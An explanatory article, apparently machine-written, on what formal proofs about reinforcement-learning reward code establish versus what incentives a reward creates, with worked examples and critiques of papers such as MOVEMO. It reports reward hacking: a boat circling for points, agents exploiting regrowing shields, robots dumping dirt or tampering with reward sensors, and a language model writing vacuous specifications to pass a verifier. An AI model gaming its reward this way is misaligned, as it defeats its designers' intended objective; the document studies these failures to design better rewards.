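# Verified reward code and safe incentives: what a proof about a reward function establishes

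## Reward functions as programs, and the two questions asked of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Another program, the reward function, computes the score. Engineers can therefore apply methods for proving programs correct to the reward function, and such a proof can rule out whole classes of bugs. How the agent behaves is a separate question, because its behavior depends not only on the reward but also on its environment and training, which a proof about the reward function need not cover.

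### States, actions, policies and return

At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, sometimes at random, and the reward function returns a number. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal version, a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a, s′) of the old state, action and new state, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The available actions and the transition probabilities make up the environment model. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

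Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ to the power k of its face value:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Take an office robot that can fetch coffee from down the corridor. Each of two steps of walking costs 1 point, and handing over the coffee on the third step earns 10. With γ = 0.9 the return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

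Suppose the robot could instead hand over a newspaper lying beside it, earning 2 points immediately and nothing afterwards. That policy has a return of 2, so fetching coffee scores better. But at γ = 0.5, fetching coffee has a return of only −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the newspaper scores better. (The two tie at γ = 0.6.) The reward function is the same program throughout, but which policy scores better depends on γ, which is not in the program's code.

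When outcomes are partly random, the best-scoring policy is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over the possible outcomes.

### Where the reward comes from

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward as a signal that arrives from the environment. In practice, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, somebody has to program it, even for a robot in the physical world. One of their own examples is a simulated office in which the agent should pick up coffee and deliver it without stepping on any of the decorations. In Python, their reward would look roughly like this:

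```
def reward(stage, events):
    if "decoration" in events:
        return 0, "end"
    if stage == "empty" and "coffee" in events:
        return 0, "carrying"
    if stage == "carrying" and "office" in events:
        return 1, "end"
    return 0, stage
```

A reward function can be written as a program that takes the stage of the task and the events of the current step, and returns a reward and the next stage. People write many reward functions this way by hand, and language models now write some of them.

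In language model training, the reward often comes from an automatic checker, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The model generates several candidate answers to a sampled question, and the question's verifier gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely. The language model is the policy, and a whole answer can count as a single action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical checkers: the algebra package SymPy and the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis,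 the reward comes from the program verifier for the Dafny programming language.

The main alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences or labels to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for checkers because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and doesn't give higher scores for flattery, and because engineers can reason about what it pushes the model toward. But a checker only works if a program can check the task, and for open-ended helpfulness it mostly can't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and claims that RLVR has only one failure mode left, an answer that passes the check without being correct. That is a fair description, but this failure mode is very broad because it covers every mismatch between the check and the task.

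### Specifications, proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies a specification, using a mathematical argument that a computer can check. The specification is a formal statement of which inputs the program may receive and what must then be true of its output. For the coffee function, it might require that, for every stage and every set of events, the reward is 1 if the stage is "carrying" and the events include "office" but not "decoration", and 0 otherwise.

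Only one return statement gives a 1. The program reaches it only if the first test fails, which means no decoration is among the events, and if the stage is "carrying" and "office" is among the events. Conversely, if those conditions hold, the first two tests fail and the third succeeds, so the program returns 1. The specification therefore holds for every input.

A test, by contrast, runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The office example has 256 possible sets of its eight kinds of event and three stages, which makes 768 inputs. A tester could try them all, and the result would be as good as a proof. But this quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A reward function that reads one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

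Checks in practice can be much less thorough than that. *UI-Mate* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Its automatically generated reward checkers must return 0 in a task's starting state and 1 in a reference finished state. A checker that returned 1 for everything except the starting state would pass both tests, which is presumably why the designers added a second stage that stress-tests each checker and assesses whether it faithfully captures the instruction.

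Every proof also rests on assumptions. The coffee function receives a list of events that separate code, the labelling function, derives from the raw state of the environment. If the labelling function misses a broken decoration, the agent gets the wrong reward even though the proof about the coffee function is still valid.

### From what the designers want to what the agent does

Between a designer's wishes and an agent's conduct lies a chain with four links:

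intended objective → specification → reward code → best-scoring policy → trained policy

The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down, such as bringing the coffee without running into people on the way. The specification captures part of this objective, and any part it leaves out is a specification omission. In the office example, none of the eight listed events records a collision with a person, so a reward that depends only on those events cannot penalize one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general pattern with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box, and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for it, but may not be able to list everything else in the room that the robot could damage.

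A specification can also include all the right terms but weight them wrongly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a weighted-sum reward for drones that act as flying base stations for a wireless network: service quality, minus penalties for energy use, collisions and other violations. The drones waste energy if the weight on service is too high, and save energy but serve users poorly if the weight on energy is too high.

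The danger in turning a specification into reward code is an ordinary programming bug. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a flaw that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it, and exploits the flaw to obtain an enormous reward. Formal verification checks code against its specification. They suggest it for bugs of this type, but warn that careful engineering would not catch every bug.

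The reward code, the discount factor and the environment together determine which policy scores best. Designers don't write this policy themselves, and they often fail to foresee it because they have overlooked something that the environment allows. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In both cases the fault was already in the specification, but it is hard to spot until someone asks what the robot could do. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent with enough access could tamper with the physical device that runs the reward code, or with the sensor that feeds it, so that the verified program no longer determines the reward.

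Finally, training may not arrive at the best-scoring policy. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, provably converges to it if the agent can store a separate estimate for every pair of state and action and tries each pair infinitely often. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds when a deep neural network replaces the table of estimates. Language models commonly score lower on new problems than on training problems. In the Dafny thesis, the final model averaged a reward of 0.752 on training problems and 0.539 on held-out ones, the latter up from 0.022 before reinforcement learning. Incomplete training can also hide a harmful best-scoring policy, because an agent that trains too briefly to find it will look well behaved.

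### Two questions

One can ask of any reward function whether its code computes what was specified. To answer, an engineer needs only the program, the specification, and knowledge of which inputs the program may receive from the environment. The answers are code-level properties, meaning facts about the program's inputs and outputs. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a realistic example, a reward that combines several checks on a model's solution to a mathematics problem. One check is whether the output of the model's program matches the answer the model reports. The two can match even when both are wrong, so the designers chose weights that make a correct answer in valid format always outscore an incorrect one. They derived an inequality to show this, assuming that each component score stays between 0 and 1.

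The other question is what maximizing the reward leads to. The answers are incentive-level properties, facts about which policies score best in a given environment, and establishing them requires a model of that environment. For example, an engineer can prove from the code alone that the reward never exceeds 1. But as Amodei and colleagues observe, a cap does not stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because doing so earns the ordinary reward for a clean room, which is within the cap, with less work.

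The standard illustration of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

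This is reward hacking, which means scoring higher on the reward while doing worse on the intended objective. Theorists have since defined it formally as a relation between two reward functions. Nothing in the account points to a bug in the score counter. Someone could presumably have proved that the counter adds the correct points for each target, and the boat would still have circled. Predicting the circling would have required facts from outside the counter, above all that the targets reappear and that three of them stand within one turning circle.

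Google DeepMind (2020) later classified the case as reward shaping, in which designers add intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn and thereby change which policy is best. By OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own scoring and not an added training aid, but the effect on the best-scoring policy is the same. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the course had had no lagoon, and they conclude that one cannot analyse a reward function apart from its environment. They also report a similar case in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. When facing a type of enemy whose shields regrow, the trained agents delayed the kill so that the shields could recover, then shot them down again.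 If the shields had not regrown, the same reward code would have given the agents no reason to wait.

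## What can be proved about reward code

An engineer can prove a good deal about a reward program without knowing anything about the environment. These proofs are useful because training is a search for high scores. A human tester might try a few dozen inputs and never trigger a rare bug. An agent in training may produce millions of inputs, and the learning algorithm makes it more likely to repeat the ones that scored well.

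Suppose a driving reward is `-damage`, and the program stores damage as a signed 16-bit integer. The largest number that fits is 32,767, and in many languages a larger count wraps around to the negative end of the range. A car with 32,769 points of damage then has a recorded damage of −32,767 and a reward of +32,767, so an agent that discovers this will crash as often as it can. Anyone who tries to prove that this reward is never positive will fail and find the overflow. Once they have fixed the counter and completed the proof, no way of driving can trigger the bug again.

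### Six properties of a reward program

The most basic property is that the program returns a number for every input it can receive, without crashing or running forever. The line `return distance / seconds` lacks this property because it crashes when `seconds` is 0, while `return distance / max(seconds, 1)` has it for ordinary numbers. A crash can go unnoticed if the training code catches the error and substitutes a reward of 0. If every ordinary step gives a reward of -1, the agent can then get a higher reward by making its reward function crash.

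Determinism means that the same inputs always produce the same reward. The line `return int(answer == key)` is deterministic, but a checker that fails any program still running after two seconds is not, because the result depends on how busy the machine is. An agent gains nothing by resubmitting the same answer to a deterministic checker, but it can gain a lot if the checker is flaky. If a wrong program passes one time in ten, twenty submissions produce at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the absence of reward-model error in RLVR to the use of a deterministic verifier instead of a learned model. Determinism can't be the whole reason, because a neural reward model with fixed weights also gives the same answer the same score each time, apart from rounding, and so repeats its mistakes.

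A reward is bounded if its size never exceeds some number R_max. The line `return max(-1, min(1, score))` keeps it between −1 and 1. Because later rewards are discounted, the return is bounded as well. Its size is at most

R_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max / (1 − γ).

If every reward lies between −1 and 1 (R_max = 1), the discounted return stays within 10 points of zero at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and within 100 at γ = 0.99. A single step can therefore add or subtract at most 1 point, and even an endless run has a finite return. The bound does not show what the agent does to get that return.

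That one-line program also gives the maximum reward to a score of NaN ("not a number"), the special value that floating-point arithmetic produces when an operation has no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity. In Python, every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so `min(1, score)` keeps the 1. The program is also bounded if it uses `min(score, 1)` instead, but a NaN score then earns a reward of −1.

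Sign properties specify whether the reward can be positive or negative, and monotonicity properties specify whether it rises or falls as an input changes. If `offset` is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right, then `return -abs(offset)` is never positive and falls as the car drifts to either side. Without `abs`, the reward would be positive left of the centre and would rise as the car drifted further left. A proof of either property rules out this mistake.

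The strongest claim about a program's output is that it equals the value of a given formula for every input. The proof about the coffee function in the previous section established such an equality. If the formula is bounded or never positive, so is the code's output. Engineers can also derive the code from a formal model. In 2023 Qian and Mitsch generated the safety-related parts of reward functions from verified models of physical systems. Such a model describes a safety envelope, the set of conditions within which the system stays safe, and their method turns it into a measure of how far inside the envelope an action keeps the system. They found that the model alone does not determine how much each aspect of safety should count, and that differences in units make the aspects hard to compare. Somebody still has to decide, for example, how many metres of clearance are worth one metre per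 second of excess speed.

The last property is that the program reads only permitted variables. The line `return int("all tests passed" in log)` is dangerous if the agent can write to the log, whereas `return int(tests_passed)` does not read the log. Stated exactly, the property requires that any two inputs with the same values for the permitted variables produce the same reward. This prevents forbidden variables from affecting the reward directly, but they may still affect it indirectly, for instance if the agent can edit the test files that determine `tests_passed`.

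### Tools, and what their proofs rest on

Type checkers take the least effort to use. They reject a program that might return text, or nothing, where the calling code needs a number. Static analysers work out the range of values each variable can take without running the program, so they are well suited to checking for overflow, division by zero and bounds violations. They can also trace which variables feed into the result.

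An SMT solver takes a property as a logical formula and searches for an input that breaks it. For the clipping program above, an engineer would ask for a score that makes the result greater than 1 or less than −1. The solver reports that there is none, which amounts to a proof. But if the engineer declared the score as a real number, the proof doesn't cover NaN. Model checkers instead explore every state that a finite model of the program can reach.

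With a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes the proof and the software checks each step. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), a project in the proof assistant Lean, explains that mathematicians can rely on the result because a core program, the kernel, checks every proof. Only the kernel has to be right, and it is small enough for people to audit. The paper also distinguishes proving a statement from writing it in Lean. The kernel can check a proof automatically, but human experts have to check that the formal statement means what its writer intended, because there is no general automatic way to do that.

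Even with the right statement, a proof about reward code depends on several assumptions outside the proof. One is that the compiler or interpreter is correct, since the proof usually concerns the source code and the machine runs a translation of it. Another is that the arithmetic in the proof matches the machine's. When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, `return int(a + b == 0.3)` gives 1 for real numbers but 0 in standard floating-point arithmetic, where the sum is 0.30000000000000004.

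The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct, whether they come from a sensor or, as in the office example, from a labelling function. *TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework for neural networks, makes this limit explicit for reinforcement learning. An external simulator can supply records of an agent's runs. Lean checks that the records have the right form and uses them in later calculations, but the proof does not cover the simulator itself.

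### MOVEMO: a checked reward for a racing car

Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, in *MOVEMO* (2018), took a reward function all the way from informal requirements to a checked model and then to a running program. Their introductory example is a reward of 1 when a variable x is at most 20, and −1 when x is greater. They state two properties of it for the model checker UPPAAL:

```
AG(reward = 1 ∨ reward = −1)
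AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0)
```

AG means "in every state of every possible run", ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". The properties are a bound and a sign condition. (Every state includes the one before anything has happened, so the bound holds only if the reward variable starts at 1 or −1.)

The full case uses TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent receives the car's position across the track, its speed, angle and damage, and readings from 19 sensors for the track edge and 36 for other cars. It controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The designers turned each goal into an automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them, with a reward attached to each state. The lane automaton has four states: centre of the road, edge of the road, off to the right and off to the left. Its reward depends on the distance from the centre, with an extra penalty if the car keeps steering the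 wrong way. Another automaton sets a target of 100 km/h on straights and a lower speed before curves. The remaining goals are to avoid damage, avoid getting stuck and keep away from other cars. A final step combines all the rewards into one number.

The model checked in the paper has 6 automata with 21 states in total. However, the paper describes one automaton for each goal and four for other vehicles, which makes eight, and does not explain the difference.

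To check the model, the designers divided the range of each signal into steps and wrote simple automata that can emit any of the resulting values. UPPAAL then examines every reachable combination, but it does not check values that fall between two steps. If a property fails, it displays a combination that breaks it. Mallozzi and colleagues report that this helped them fix mistakes in their reward functions before training.

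Next, software translates the UPPAAL model into a monitor for a tool called LARVA. The monitor is a Java program that runs alongside the agent and issues the rewards. Fixed rules turn a condition on a transition in UPPAAL into the same condition in LARVA, and a clock into a timer. Mallozzi and colleagues argue that the monitor's rewards therefore satisfy the verified properties. That follows if the translation preserves the model's behaviour, but they give only the rules and do not prove that it does.

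The check covers the reward function's inputs. The automata that stand in for the environment contain no car physics, so the modeled speed can presumably jump from 0 to 100 km/h in one step. The guarantee is therefore broad enough to include situations that no real car could get into. But without physics in the model, UPPAAL cannot be used to determine what steering left leads to or which policy scores best. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews methods for the separate task of checking a policy, which try to prove that a trained policy avoids collisions, withstands noisy or hostile inputs, or completes its task. Those properties depend on how the policy interacts with its environment, and the UPPAAL model contains neither a policy nor a realistic environment.

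Mallozzi and colleagues then trained agents with their reward and with a benchmark reward from earlier work on the same simulator. The figures are averages over 100 training runs, each lasting until the agent had completed 20 laps.

| Reward and track | Training time (hours) | Episodes | In centre of road (%) | Stuck (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, no opponents | 3.4 | 302.8 | 60.9 | 5.3 |
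| MOVEMO, no opponents | 2.1 | 146.2 | 83.6 | 4.6 |
| Benchmark, opponents | 13.1 | 1312.7 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| MOVEMO, opponents | 12.0 | 925.7 | 61.4 | 37.2 |

On an empty track, the new reward did better than the benchmark on every measure. With other cars present, the agent still learned faster and kept to the centre more, but it got stuck more often, even though the new reward included a penalty for getting stuck. These results don't contradict the verification, because no verified property concerned how often the car would get stuck. The gains don't show that verification helped either, because the experiment compared two different reward functions. A fair test would have compared one reward function before and after fixing the bugs found with UPPAAL.

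The benchmark may have had a bug of its own. As the paper prints it, the reward is

V cos θ − V sin θ − V × |trackPos|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between its direction and the track, and trackPos is its distance from the centre. The middle term should penalize sideways motion. But sin θ is negative when the car points to one particular side, and the penalty then becomes a bonus. At 100 km/h in the centre of the track, a car pointing straight ahead earns 100 points, and a car pointing 45 degrees to the favoured side earns about 141. An absolute value around the sine would cure this, and the code that the team ran may well have had one. If it didn't, some of the gap in the table comes from a fault in the benchmark that a simple sign check would have caught.

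### The two printed properties

The paper prints two of the properties that the team verified for the racing car. In words, the speed property is that a deviation of more than 10 km/h from the target speed should earn a negative speed reward. The formula is

```
AG(Speed.goingStraight ∧ (goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10)
   ⇒ speedX_reward < 0)
```

where ∧ means "and". With a target of 100 km/h, the condition holds for a car doing 80, because 100 − 80 is 20. For a car doing 130 the difference is −30, and the condition is false. The formula therefore covers driving too slowly and leaves out driving too fast. A reward function that paid a bonus at 130 km/h would pass.

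The other property concerns the combined reward. In words, a car in the centre of a straight road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of the target speed, should receive a positive total. The formula is

```
AG(TrackPos.centerRoad ∧ Speed.goingStraight ∧ Damage.no
   ∧ (speederror < 10) ∧ (goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10)
   ⇒ combined_reward > 0)
```

The paper never defines `speederror`, but it presumably means the distance between the car's speed and the target. If so, the condition requires the speed to be both less than 10 km/h from the target and more than 10 km/h below it, which is impossible.

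In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A property whose condition can never be true therefore holds for every program and is called vacuous. UPPAAL would verify such a property even for a reward function that returned −1000 in every state.

`speederror` could also mean the car's speed minus the target. It would then be negative for a slow car, and a car doing 80 km/h would meet the whole condition. The property would be a real constraint, but it would require a positive total for cars that are too slow and leave out cars near the target speed, which are the ones the wording describes.

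The most likely explanation is a misprint. The problematic clause also appears in the speed property, and without it the formula matches the wording (if `speederror` is the distance from the target). Perhaps somebody copied it from there while writing the paper, and the UPPAAL file was correct. Mallozzi reprinted the formula unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), and again left `speederror` undefined.

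Engineers can easily guard against vacuity by using the model checker to test whether any run reaches a state in which the condition is true. They can also replace the reward function with an obviously bad one, such as a constant −1, and see whether the property still passes. Both checks matter more when a machine writes the specifications. In *Re:Form* (2025), a language model in training exploited its reward by writing weak specifications that trivially passed the Dafny verifier.

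### Machine-checked theorems about utility and return

Proof assistants can check general theorems about rewards as well as particular programs. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in Lean. The theorem, from 1944, gives conditions under which a single number per outcome can represent someone's preferences. Anyone who writes a reward function assumes that such a representation is possible. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) had already formalized the theorem in Isabelle.

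The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons never run in a circle. It also assumes continuity, which means that if the person ranks three lotteries from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst beats the middle one, and some other mixture loses to it. Finally, it assumes independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers. These assumptions imply that there is a utility function u, which gives a number to each outcome, such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

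The proof constructs u by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person finds it exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In Li's holiday example, a guaranteed trip to Rome has utility 0.7 if it is as good as a 70 percent chance of Paris and a 30 percent chance of a remote village. Li also proves that u is unique except for its scale and zero point, so any other function that represents the same preferences equals a × u + b for some positive a. He also proves that his version of independence is equivalent to the textbook one.

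The assumptions require preferences to be consistent but don't restrict what someone prefers. Someone who ranks the village above Rome and Rome above Paris can satisfy every assumption, and the theorem then guarantees them a utility function too.

Li also applies the framework to AI safety, but the formal statements there are much weaker than the description around them. His structure for an AI system with aligned preferences includes a safety constraint, which requires that for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophic outcome, there is a lottery the system prefers to it. But "prefers" in the code means "considers at least as good", and Li proves elsewhere in the paper that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The constraint therefore holds for every system, including one that ranks catastrophe above everything else.

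A companion condition is supposed to make the system defer to human preferences, but the printed code reverses it. As Li explains the condition, if humans prefer p to every lottery they rank below q, the system should prefer p to q. The code swaps p and q in the "if" part. For humans who rank Paris first and the village last, the code therefore requires the system to rank the village at least as high as Paris.

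Li claims that a reward model fitted to enough consistent data will have complete and non-circular preferences. The text presents this as proved, but in the code it is an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and "enough data" means at least one comparison. If the model's preferences come from its utility function, as Li evidently intends, the claim is true but needs no data, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is never circular. But the printed definition makes those preferences only a default that a user can override. A user could supply a model that ranks one pair of lotteries and nothing else. That model would fit a dataset consisting of that pair but couldn't compare any other lotteries, so the axiom is false for it. Adding a false axiom to Lean makes it possible to prove any statement. The utility theorem is unaffected because its proof doesn't use the axiom.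 Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and it is worth running when reading a machine-checked safety claim.

The results in *TorchLean* are closer to the return that an agent maximizes. They concern the Bellman operator, a rule for improving a table of guesses about the return obtainable from each state. For each state s, the rule replaces the old guess V(s) with

the maximum over actions a of the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).

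The rule sets each state's new guess to the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state, under the best action. *TorchLean* includes Lean proofs that, for bounded tables, raising the guesses never lowers the result, and that each application shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor. If two tables differ by at most 8 points in every state and γ is 0.9, they differ by at most 7.2 after one application. Repeated applications shrink the difference toward zero, so the rule can leave at most one bounded table unchanged. In a finite environment that table exists, and it gives the highest expected return from each state. The rule requires the probability of each next state s′, so *TorchLean* includes a small grid world whose transitions are written in Lean.

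## What it means for a reward to give safe incentives

The Bellman rule requires the probability of each next state, and so does any claim about which policies score best. Such a claim therefore depends on both the reward function and an environment model.

### A condition on every near-best policy

Let R be a reward function, M an environment model and γ a fixed discount factor. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under R in M, and J* for the highest expected return that any policy achieves. Let ψ (psi) be a condition on behaviour, such as "never enters the server room". Then R has the incentive-level property ψ in M, with tolerance ε (epsilon), if

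for every policy π: if J(π) ≥ J* − ε, then π satisfies ψ in M.

With ε = 0, only the best-scoring policies have to satisfy ψ. A positive ε extends the requirement to policies that score almost as well. In a finite environment with γ below 1, some policy always achieves J*, so the property cannot hold vacuously.

A code-level property has a different form:

for every input x that R may receive: x and R(x) satisfy φ.

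Some code-level properties, such as monotonicity, compare two inputs instead of looking at one. But none of them mentions M or a policy.

The word "every" in the incentive-level definition matters because policies can tie. If a reward function always returns 0, all policies are best-scoring, including the harmful ones. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that the agent may choose whichever near-best policy suits the designer least. Their designer lists the admissible actions in each state and looks for a reward under which every near-best policy takes only admissible actions in the states it visits. They measure the tolerance for "near-best" on the return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a tolerance of 0.1 is 1 point of return at γ = 0.9 and 10 points at γ = 0.99.

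### A robot that can put the dirt back

In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that an agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up might bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again.

In a very small version, a robot with an empty bin stands over one pile of dirt. At each step it can pick up the pile, dump its bin on the floor, or wait. It earns a reward of 1 for each pile it picks up and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

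```
def reward(dirt_on_floor, action):
    return int(dirt_on_floor and action == "pick up")
```

It is easy to prove that this program is deterministic, returns a number from 0 to 1 for every input, and computes its formula, which is 1 if there is dirt on the floor and the action is "pick up", and 0 otherwise.

A robot that picks up the pile and then waits forever has a return of 1. A robot that picks up the pile, dumps it, picks it up again and so on earns 1 on every other step:

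1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

No policy earns more reward, because the robot can't earn reward two steps in a row: it has to dump the dirt before it can pick it up again. The best policy leaves the floor dirty half the time.

Suppose somebody locks the bin, so that the dump command does nothing. The code and its possible inputs are the same, and every proof about the code is still valid. But the highest possible return is now 1, and every policy that achieves it picks up the pile at once, after which the floor stays clean. Let ψ be "the floor is clean from the end of the first step onwards". Every optimal policy satisfies ψ when the bin is locked, but not when it is unlocked. Facts about the code alone are true in both cases, so a proof that every optimal policy satisfies ψ must also use the fact that the bin is locked.

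The locked robot is harmless partly because the model contains nothing else for it to damage. Once it has picked up the pile, it can earn no more reward, so all its later choices score the same. If the model also contained a vase, some of the best-scoring policies would clean the floor and then smash the vase.

Amodei and colleagues describe the same trap with a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses. Bleach use is ordinarily a good guide to how much the robot has cleaned, but if there is a drain, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down it. *Intelligent Agents* lists four things that determine which action is rational: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions it can take, and what it has perceived so far. A proof about reward code concerns only the performance measure.

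### Changing the reward instead

A designer who can't lock the bin can change the reward. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* suggests a point for each clean square at each time step. In the small example, the robot would get a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor. A robot that cleans once and stops now has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the robot that keeps dumping still gets 5.26. Cleaning once is the best policy even with the bin unlocked. Yet the new program has the same properties as the old one, in that it always returns a number, is deterministic, stays between 0 and 1, and equals its formula.

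Russell and Norvig pointed out a practical drawback of the new reward in 1995, which is that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. The new reward can also score two behaviors equally when the designer cares which one the agent chooses. The later edition compares an agent that does a mediocre job all the time with one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. Both can achieve the same average cleanliness, so a reward based on that average gives the agent no reason to prefer steady work.

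Banihashem and colleagues look for the smallest change to a reward function that makes every near-best policy admissible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, even if a fairly rough approximation would do, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from the number of admissible policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. With two admissible actions in each of 50 states, there are about 10¹⁵ admissible policies.

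The problem is easy when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose that in a single state a forbidden action earns 5 and a permitted one earns 3, and the designer wants the permitted action to lead by 1 point. Under the paper's formula, the smallest change lowers the 5 to 3.5 and raises the 3 to 4.5. The formula measures the total change by the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes, so two changes of 1.5 count as less than one change of 3. The dirt robot's case is not this easy, because dumping earns nothing on the step when it happens and is attractive only because of the state that follows.

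### Why a bound excludes no behaviour

It is tempting to think that a bounded reward at least prevents extreme behaviour. In a continuing task, one that never ends, it doesn't. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number a and then adds b. A policy with return G now has the return

aG + b / (1 − γ).

Both a and the added constant are the same for every policy, so whichever policy scored higher before still scores higher. A designer can therefore rescale any bounded reward, with values between L and U, to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting L and dividing by U − L.

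Suppose a robot receives a reward of 50 for each step on which it smashes a vase and −10 for every other step. Adding 10 to each reward and dividing by 60 gives a reward of 1 for smashing a vase and 0 otherwise. An engineer can now prove that the reward never exceeds 1, but the best-scoring policies are the same as before and still smash vases. Policies that scored within 6 points of the best now score within 0.1, so the tolerance for near-best policies must also be divided by 60.

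Clipping, by contrast, can change which policy is best. The coffee robot from the first section gets rewards of −1, −1 and 10 for fetching coffee and 2 for handing over the newspaper. If the designer clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the coffee and the newspaper are both worth 1. Fetching coffee then returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09 and the newspaper returns 1, so the robot should hand over the newspaper. Dividing every reward by 10 would also keep the rewards within that range, but fetching coffee would still return more, 0.62 compared with 0.2.

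The rescaling argument has an exception when episodes can end, because an agent whose episode has ended stops collecting the added b. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and that every other step earns 0. Finishing at once returns 1 and waiting forever returns 0. Now add 0.5 to every step. Finishing at once returns 1.5, but waiting forever returns 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that waits k steps before finishing gets

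5 − 3.5 × 0.9ᵏ,

which rises with every extra step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, adding anything more than 1/9 of a point per step is enough to make waiting forever the best policy.

Subtracting a constant can do the opposite. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 on every step, and its episode ends if it drives down the stairs. Working forever returns 5, and driving down the stairs at once returns 0.5. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward changes these returns to −5 and −0.5, so driving down the stairs now gives the higher return.

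These cases show that adding a constant can be dangerous, but they don't make a bound any more informative. Dividing by a positive number without adding anything preserves the order of policies in every task, and it brings any bounded reward into the range from −1 to 1. A designer who does need to add a constant can keep paying it after the episode ends. In the goal example, finishing at once then returns 1 + 5 = 6, which again beats waiting. (Potential-based shaping, which the next section covers, adds amounts that vary from state to state without changing the best policies.)

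### Determinism and equality with a formula

Requiring a reward to be deterministic doesn't rule out any behaviour either. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the expected return as a sum over all pairs of state and action. Each term is the pair's average reward multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later times discounted. Since the sum uses only the average reward for each pair, replacing a random reward with its average leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

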